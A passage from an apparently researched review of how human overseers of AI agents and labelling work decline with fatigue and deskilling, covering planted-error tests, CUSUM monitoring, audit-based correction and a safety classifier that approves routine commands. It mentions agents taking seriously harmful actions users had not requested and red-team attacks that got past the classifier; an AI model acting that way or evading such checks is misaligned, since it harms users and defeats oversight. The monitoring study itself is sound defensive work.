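Feedback on whether the person had been right contributed little to these gains. Without it, the network still gained 3.0, 2.1 and 0.9 points, since the simulated people's accuracy declined at the same times in testing as in training. Feedback helped more when accuracy dropped unexpectedly, adding 0.2 to 0.6 points during a temporary 15-point drop.

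Other tests covered chest X-rays and hate speech. For the X-rays, the timing of the decline came from a study that compared trainee radiologists' drafts of 117,402 reports with the final versions over the working week. The network raised the average AUC across 14 findings from 0.792 to 0.836 with the general pattern of decline, and from 0.774 to 0.806 with the emergency department's pattern.

But the researchers had greatly exaggerated the decline. When they based it on real radiologists' accuracy, it was too small to change which cases the system should defer. So they enlarged the swings until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%, and they call the result a stress test. A method that ignored time might do just as well for a radiologist whose accuracy varies by an ordinary amount.

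For hate speech, the simulated person judged sequences of ten tweets. The network gained 1.4 points when the person's accuracy fell steadily, 1.3 when it followed FALCON's warm-up and fatigue curve, and 0.9 when it improved with practice.

All of these tests were short, and one shows why that matters. The researchers trained the network on sequences of 50 images, then extended the sequences to 60, with the person's accuracy 10 points lower than at the end of training. The network was still 8.2 points better than the method that ignored time for the worker with the steep decline, but 1.6 points worse for the worker who changed gradually. A policy that has learned how a person's accuracy usually changes over a short session may therefore do harm in a longer one.

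A system that relies on deferred cases for feedback gets no new results from a person once it rates them unreliable and stops deferring to them, so it can't detect when they recover. The paper suggests still deferring an occasional case to check.

### What a developer would need to measure

| | Turan's guard | FALCON | *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What lowers accuracy | Number of requests | Number of cases handled, after a warm-up | Position in the sequence |
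| Needed in advance | The fatigue curve and a risk score for each action | Cases with known answers and a range of plausible fatigue curves | Cases with known answers and a pattern of accuracy over time |
| Observed in use | Risk scores | The case and the workload so far | The case and whether the person was right on deferred cases |
| Does deferring a case affect later accuracy? | Yes | Yes | No |

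Counting an overseer's workload is easy, but the count can't show that they slept badly or have stopped reading the prompts. The results of cases deferred to them could show both, but the results of approved commands may arrive months later or never. A developer could use the count to plan how much to ask of the overseer, then correct the plan as results come in.

All three papers simulate fatigue. Even the replayed answers came from people who had labelled every image, so the system's requests never changed how tired they were. The most useful experiment would randomly assign reviewers different numbers of requests and compare how often they catch the same dangerous actions. Yan's study came close to this design but used 18 requests. A version with hundreds could measure the curve that Turan had to assume.

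Until then, a developer can at least limit each reviewer's workload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum and letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. When requests exceed the maximum, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

Adding reviewers can help much more than improving the threshold. In the example with 100 actions, one reviewer catches at most 66% of the danger when the actions come in random order. Two reviewers who take 50 each catch 87%, and four who take 25 each catch all of it if, as Turan assumes, a fresh reviewer misses nothing. Slowing the agent down helps only if reviewers recover between requests, and neither Turan's curve nor FALCON's includes recovery within a session.

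## Detecting decline and correcting for it

Limiting requests may slow an overseer's decline, but the developer still has to find out whether the overseer is declining. Approval rates can't show this, so the most direct method is to plant errors and count how many the overseer catches.

### Planted threats at airports

Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test if their catch rate falls below a minimum (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

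Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years to find how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. With about 100 images per screener, 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, and the rest was chance. Reaching 90% took an average of 481 images, more than the 345 a typical screener saw in six months. The number of images needed rose over the years because more screeners caught nearly all of them, which made it harder to rank screeners by their scores.

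Screeners' scores on planted images predicted their performance on real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of the items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding an item. But screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of real objects, so the scores are better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

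### Gold questions for raters

In crowdsourcing, planted items with known answers are called gold questions. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes them as one of the most objective measures of a worker's performance and cites a study that got the best results by spreading them evenly through the work. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), one rule of thumb is to use the square root of the number of labels, so a rater who gives 10,000 labels would get 100 gold questions.

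Comparisons between two answers are harder to test because they often have no correct label, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends gold questions that look like ordinary ones and have a highly certain answer. A decline is easier to detect when the answer is more certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, detecting a halving of a rater's precision takes about 84 questions per period if the two answers' rewards differ by 3, but about 287 if they differ by 1.

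Many projects use simpler attention checks, which tell the rater which option to choose. These show whether the rater is reading, but not whether they judge well. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a candidate who passed the attention checks but whose labels on one question hardly agreed with anyone else's (an average kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

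The timing of attention tests also affects what they can detect. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that, for a large preference dataset, attention tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks, and a queue of work could move to the main phase only after raters had passed 85% of them. This requirement screens out careless raters, but tests given during training can't detect a decline that begins months later.

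### How many planted errors it takes

To compare a catch rate of p₁ in one period with p₂ in another, a developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

planted errors in each period. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

| Fall in catch rate | Planted errors per period |
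|---|---|
| 17% to 5% | 103 |
| 95% to 85% | 137 |
| 80% to 60% | 79 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 |

A developer who sees 100 prompts a day, three of them planted, would need about seven working weeks to answer 103 planted prompts. That is fast enough to notice deskilling but far too slow to measure one person's fatigue. A company with 103 reviewers could plant one error in each person's first hour and another in their last, and so measure the group's average decline within a day.

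### A running test for change

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test updates a score after every planted error, so it can detect a clear decline before two complete batches are finished. For example, a developer might use it to check whether a reviewer who normally catches 80% of planted errors has dropped to 60%.

1. Start the score at 0.
2. After a miss, add ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69, because a miss is twice as likely at the lower catch rate. After a catch, subtract ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.29. In round numbers, add 2 for a miss and subtract 1 for a catch.
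3. If the score falls below 0, reset it to 0, so that a long good record can't hide a recent decline.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 10.

If the reviewer misses two planted errors, catches one and then misses four more, the score goes 2, 4, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, and the alarm sounds.

| Actual catch rate | Average number of planted errors before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 80% (no decline) | 658 |
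| 70% | 89 |
| 60% | 32 |

With three planted errors a day, the test detects a drop to 60% after an average of about 11 working days, while completing each batch of 79 errors would take 26 working days. The test would raise a false alarm about once every 220 working days for one reviewer, and every four or five working days across a team of 50. An alarm should therefore lead to more testing before anyone concludes that the reviewer has declined.

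To tell a stricter criterion from lower sensitivity, the developer also needs sound items with known answers. The airport data had none.

### Objections to planted errors

Planting errors makes faults more common, which changes how reviewers judge. Suppose one command in 1,000 is genuinely faulty, and planting raises the share of faulty commands to 3.1%. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, the best criterion drops from 3.26 to 1.62, and the catch rate rises from about 1% to 29%. If planting never stops and the reviewer can't tell planted faults from real ones, the higher catch rate applies to both, which is partly why airports do it. If the developer plants errors only in occasional test weeks, the results will overstate the catch rate for the rest of the year.

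A change in the planting rate can also look like a change in skill. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that d′ fell when they told screeners to reject bags more readily. A likely reason is that threats vary in difficulty more than harmless bags do, whereas d′ assumes equal variation. They recommend also calculating

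d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)],

where s is the spread of the evidence for harmless items divided by the spread for faulty ones, about 0.5 or 0.6 in baggage screening. With s = 0.6, a reviewer who goes from catching 80% with 10% false alarms to catching 68% with 3% has the same d_a of 1.95, although d′ rises from 2.12 to 2.36.

Reviewers may also recognise planted items. In the 2022 study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners judged 34% of planted images unrealistic, for example because a gun passed through the heel of a shoe or lay in plain view. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to bags.

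These flaws mattered little. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 planted images and estimated that without badly aligned threats, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Screeners' familiarity with the images may be a bigger problem. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, catch rates rose over the four years, but it is unclear from the data whether screeners improved or came to know the images. Crowdworkers likewise flag gold questions that come from a small, repeated pool.

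Planted errors still cover only the faults someone thought of. A developer can add real faults that were discovered after an overseer approved the work, and can ask outsiders to invent new ones, much as airports run covert security tests. Neither method will cover a kind of fault that nobody has noticed.

### Indirect signs

Companies already record how long reviews take and how often people refuse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that drop while approvals stay constant, falling rates of disagreement, and reviewers who stop asking for information when the stakes rise.

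| Sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | That someone approved a long change too quickly to have read it | Whether a faster reviewer is careless or practised, or whether a slow one found the fault |
| Override rate | That the reviewer, the system or the mix of requests has changed | Which of them changed |
| Comments | That reviewers are writing less, or about different things | Whether they are checking less or finding fewer problems |
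| Requests for evidence | Whether people look further when an action is riskier | Whether they understood what they found |

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month field trial at an international airport that compared two of these signs with screeners' detection of planted threats. As a session went on, screeners spent less time on each bag and sent fewer bags for a manual search, whatever the pace of work. But their catch rate fell only when bags came quickly. At a normal pace, a company relying on either sign would have inferred a decline in detection that the planted threats did not confirm.

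Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. If a company requires 30 seconds per review, some reviewers will leave the prompt open for 30 seconds. Indirect signs are most useful for deciding whom to test with more planted errors.

### Correcting an average with an audit

A developer can also correct for errors without knowing what caused them. The method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for combining many cheap predictions from a model with a few trusted labels. Here, the cheap labels come from raters who may have declined. The developer picks some of the items at random, and a trusted process judges them again. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets it out, the estimate of the true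 average is

λ × (average rater label on unaudited items) + average over audited items of (trusted label − λ × rater label).

The two terms with λ cancel on average because the audited items are chosen at random, leaving the average trusted label. This holds for any fixed λ and any pattern of rater error, including errors that favour polished answers or get worse every afternoon.

Suppose raters have marked 10,000 answers as acceptable or not, and trusted judges audit 300 of them. Raters accepted 87% of the other 9,700. Among the 300, raters accepted 255, of which the judges rejected 36. Raters rejected 45, of which the judges accepted 6. The judges therefore accepted 225, which is 30 fewer than the raters, so the raters' acceptance rate was too high by 30/300, or 10 percentage points. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 87% − 10% = 77%.

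| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' labels alone | 87% | ±0.7 points |
| Audited answers alone | 75% | ±4.9 points |
| Both, with λ = 1 | 77% | ±4.1 points |
| Both, with λ = 0.70 | 76.4% | ±4.0 points |

The interval computed from the raters' labels alone is the narrowest, but it misses the true value. *Prediction-Powered Inference* found that intervals from uncorrected predictions also missed the true value in every application it tested.

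The last row uses the value of λ that gives the least uncertainty. *PPI++* (2023) gives a method for choosing this value from the data. If the raters' labels became worthless, λ would move towards 0 and the estimate would depend on the audit alone. In this example, 300 audits combined with the raters' labels give an estimate as precise as about 460 audits alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating in advance how many trusted labels a study needs.

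The guarantee depends on the trusted judges being accurate. If they missed a third of the 36 wrong acceptances, the correction would shrink from 10 points to 6 and the estimate would rise to 81%. They should therefore judge without seeing the rater's label, work in short, varied sessions, and be tested with planted errors too.

The correction also applies only to averages. Spreading 300 audits over a year leaves 25 a month, which on their own can measure each month's average only to within about 17 points. A reward model's training loss is also an average, so the same correction could in principle apply to training. But 300 audits can't reveal every kind of answer that raters misjudge.

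Measuring rare failures takes far larger samples. If one approved command in 1,000 is harmful, an audit of 300 approved commands will find no harmful ones about 74% of the time. Estimating that rate to within a fifth of its value would take a sample of about 96,000. Auditing riskier commands more often helps, as long as every command has a known chance of selection and the developer weights the results accordingly.

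### Breaks, pace and rotation

European rules limit continuous baggage screening to 20 minutes. In a field trial, Buser and colleagues let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes, while 19 others kept to the usual limit. The first group averaged 35 minutes per session and caught 85.5% of planted threats, compared with 21 minutes and 85.7% for the second. Screeners in the first group could stop when they felt tired, so the result doesn't show that a compulsory hour would be safe.

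Pace mattered more. The paper cites an earlier airport study in which the catch rate fell from 94% to 87% over 30 minutes, but only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute. It also cites a simulation in which professional screeners who worked for an hour without stopping reported more distress than those who took breaks. A company could therefore start by slowing the flow of requests and letting reviewers choose their breaks. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* finds apparently contradictory evidence on how long people should work without a break.

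Rotation gives reviewers a rest from one task without stopping work, so it should help with fatigue and boredom. The airport trial can't isolate the effect of rotation, because after each session screeners either took a break or moved to another position. None of these studies tested people who approve an AI agent's commands.

### Remedies for automation bias and lost skill

Breaks won't help a reviewer who is rested but still follows the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own judgement before they see that answer. This made little difference in the Milan experiment with radiologists, but it does give the developer a continuous record of unaided performance, which could show reviewers' skills fading.

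Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI to counter deskilling. The Polish colonoscopy results suggest that this may not be enough without feedback. Feedback has some support from *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, which tested a set of standard quality methods on crowdworkers drawing boxes around objects in images. Only visible gold questions, which regularly told workers how accurate they were, improved the results. That task was short and had clear answers, so the finding may not apply to maintaining a programmer's judgement over years.

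A second reviewer can compensate for many kinds of decline if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If either can reject an item, two reviewers who each independently catch 60% of faults and wrongly reject 10% of sound items will together catch 84% of faults and wrongly reject 19% of sound items. The second reviewer adds little when the same fluent explanation misleads both or when both have lost the same skill. Pairing a reviewer with an unaided colleague should therefore work better than pairing two reviewers who have seen the same AI summary.

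### Handing routine approvals to a classifier

The most drastic remedy is to stop asking people to approve routine actions. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and fatigue doesn't affect it. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the test, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

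The objection is that the classifier also needs an overseer. It can fail in ways that a person wouldn't, and its failures can change with every update. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

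Asking people to watch everything the classifier allows would make the original problem worse, because they would see faults even more rarely than before. If 300 of 10,000 commands are dangerous and the classifier blocks 89% of those, 33 remain among about 9,700, or roughly one in 300, compared with one in 33 without the classifier.

People can instead check the classifier's performance as a whole, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. Planted errors suit this well, because a classifier can process thousands of them without the fatigue or heightened expectation of faults that would affect a human reviewer. About 207 planted commands per version would distinguish a block rate of 89% from one of 79%. People would then use random audits to look for faults that nobody thought to plant.

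This reduces how much human judgement is needed, but not how skilled it must be. Someone still has to invent the planted commands and judge the audited ones, and would get little practice if the classifier handled everything else. A company could keep its auditors in practice by regularly sending them ordinary commands with the classifier's verdict hidden. If it chose those commands at random, the auditors' answers would also serve as the audit sample.
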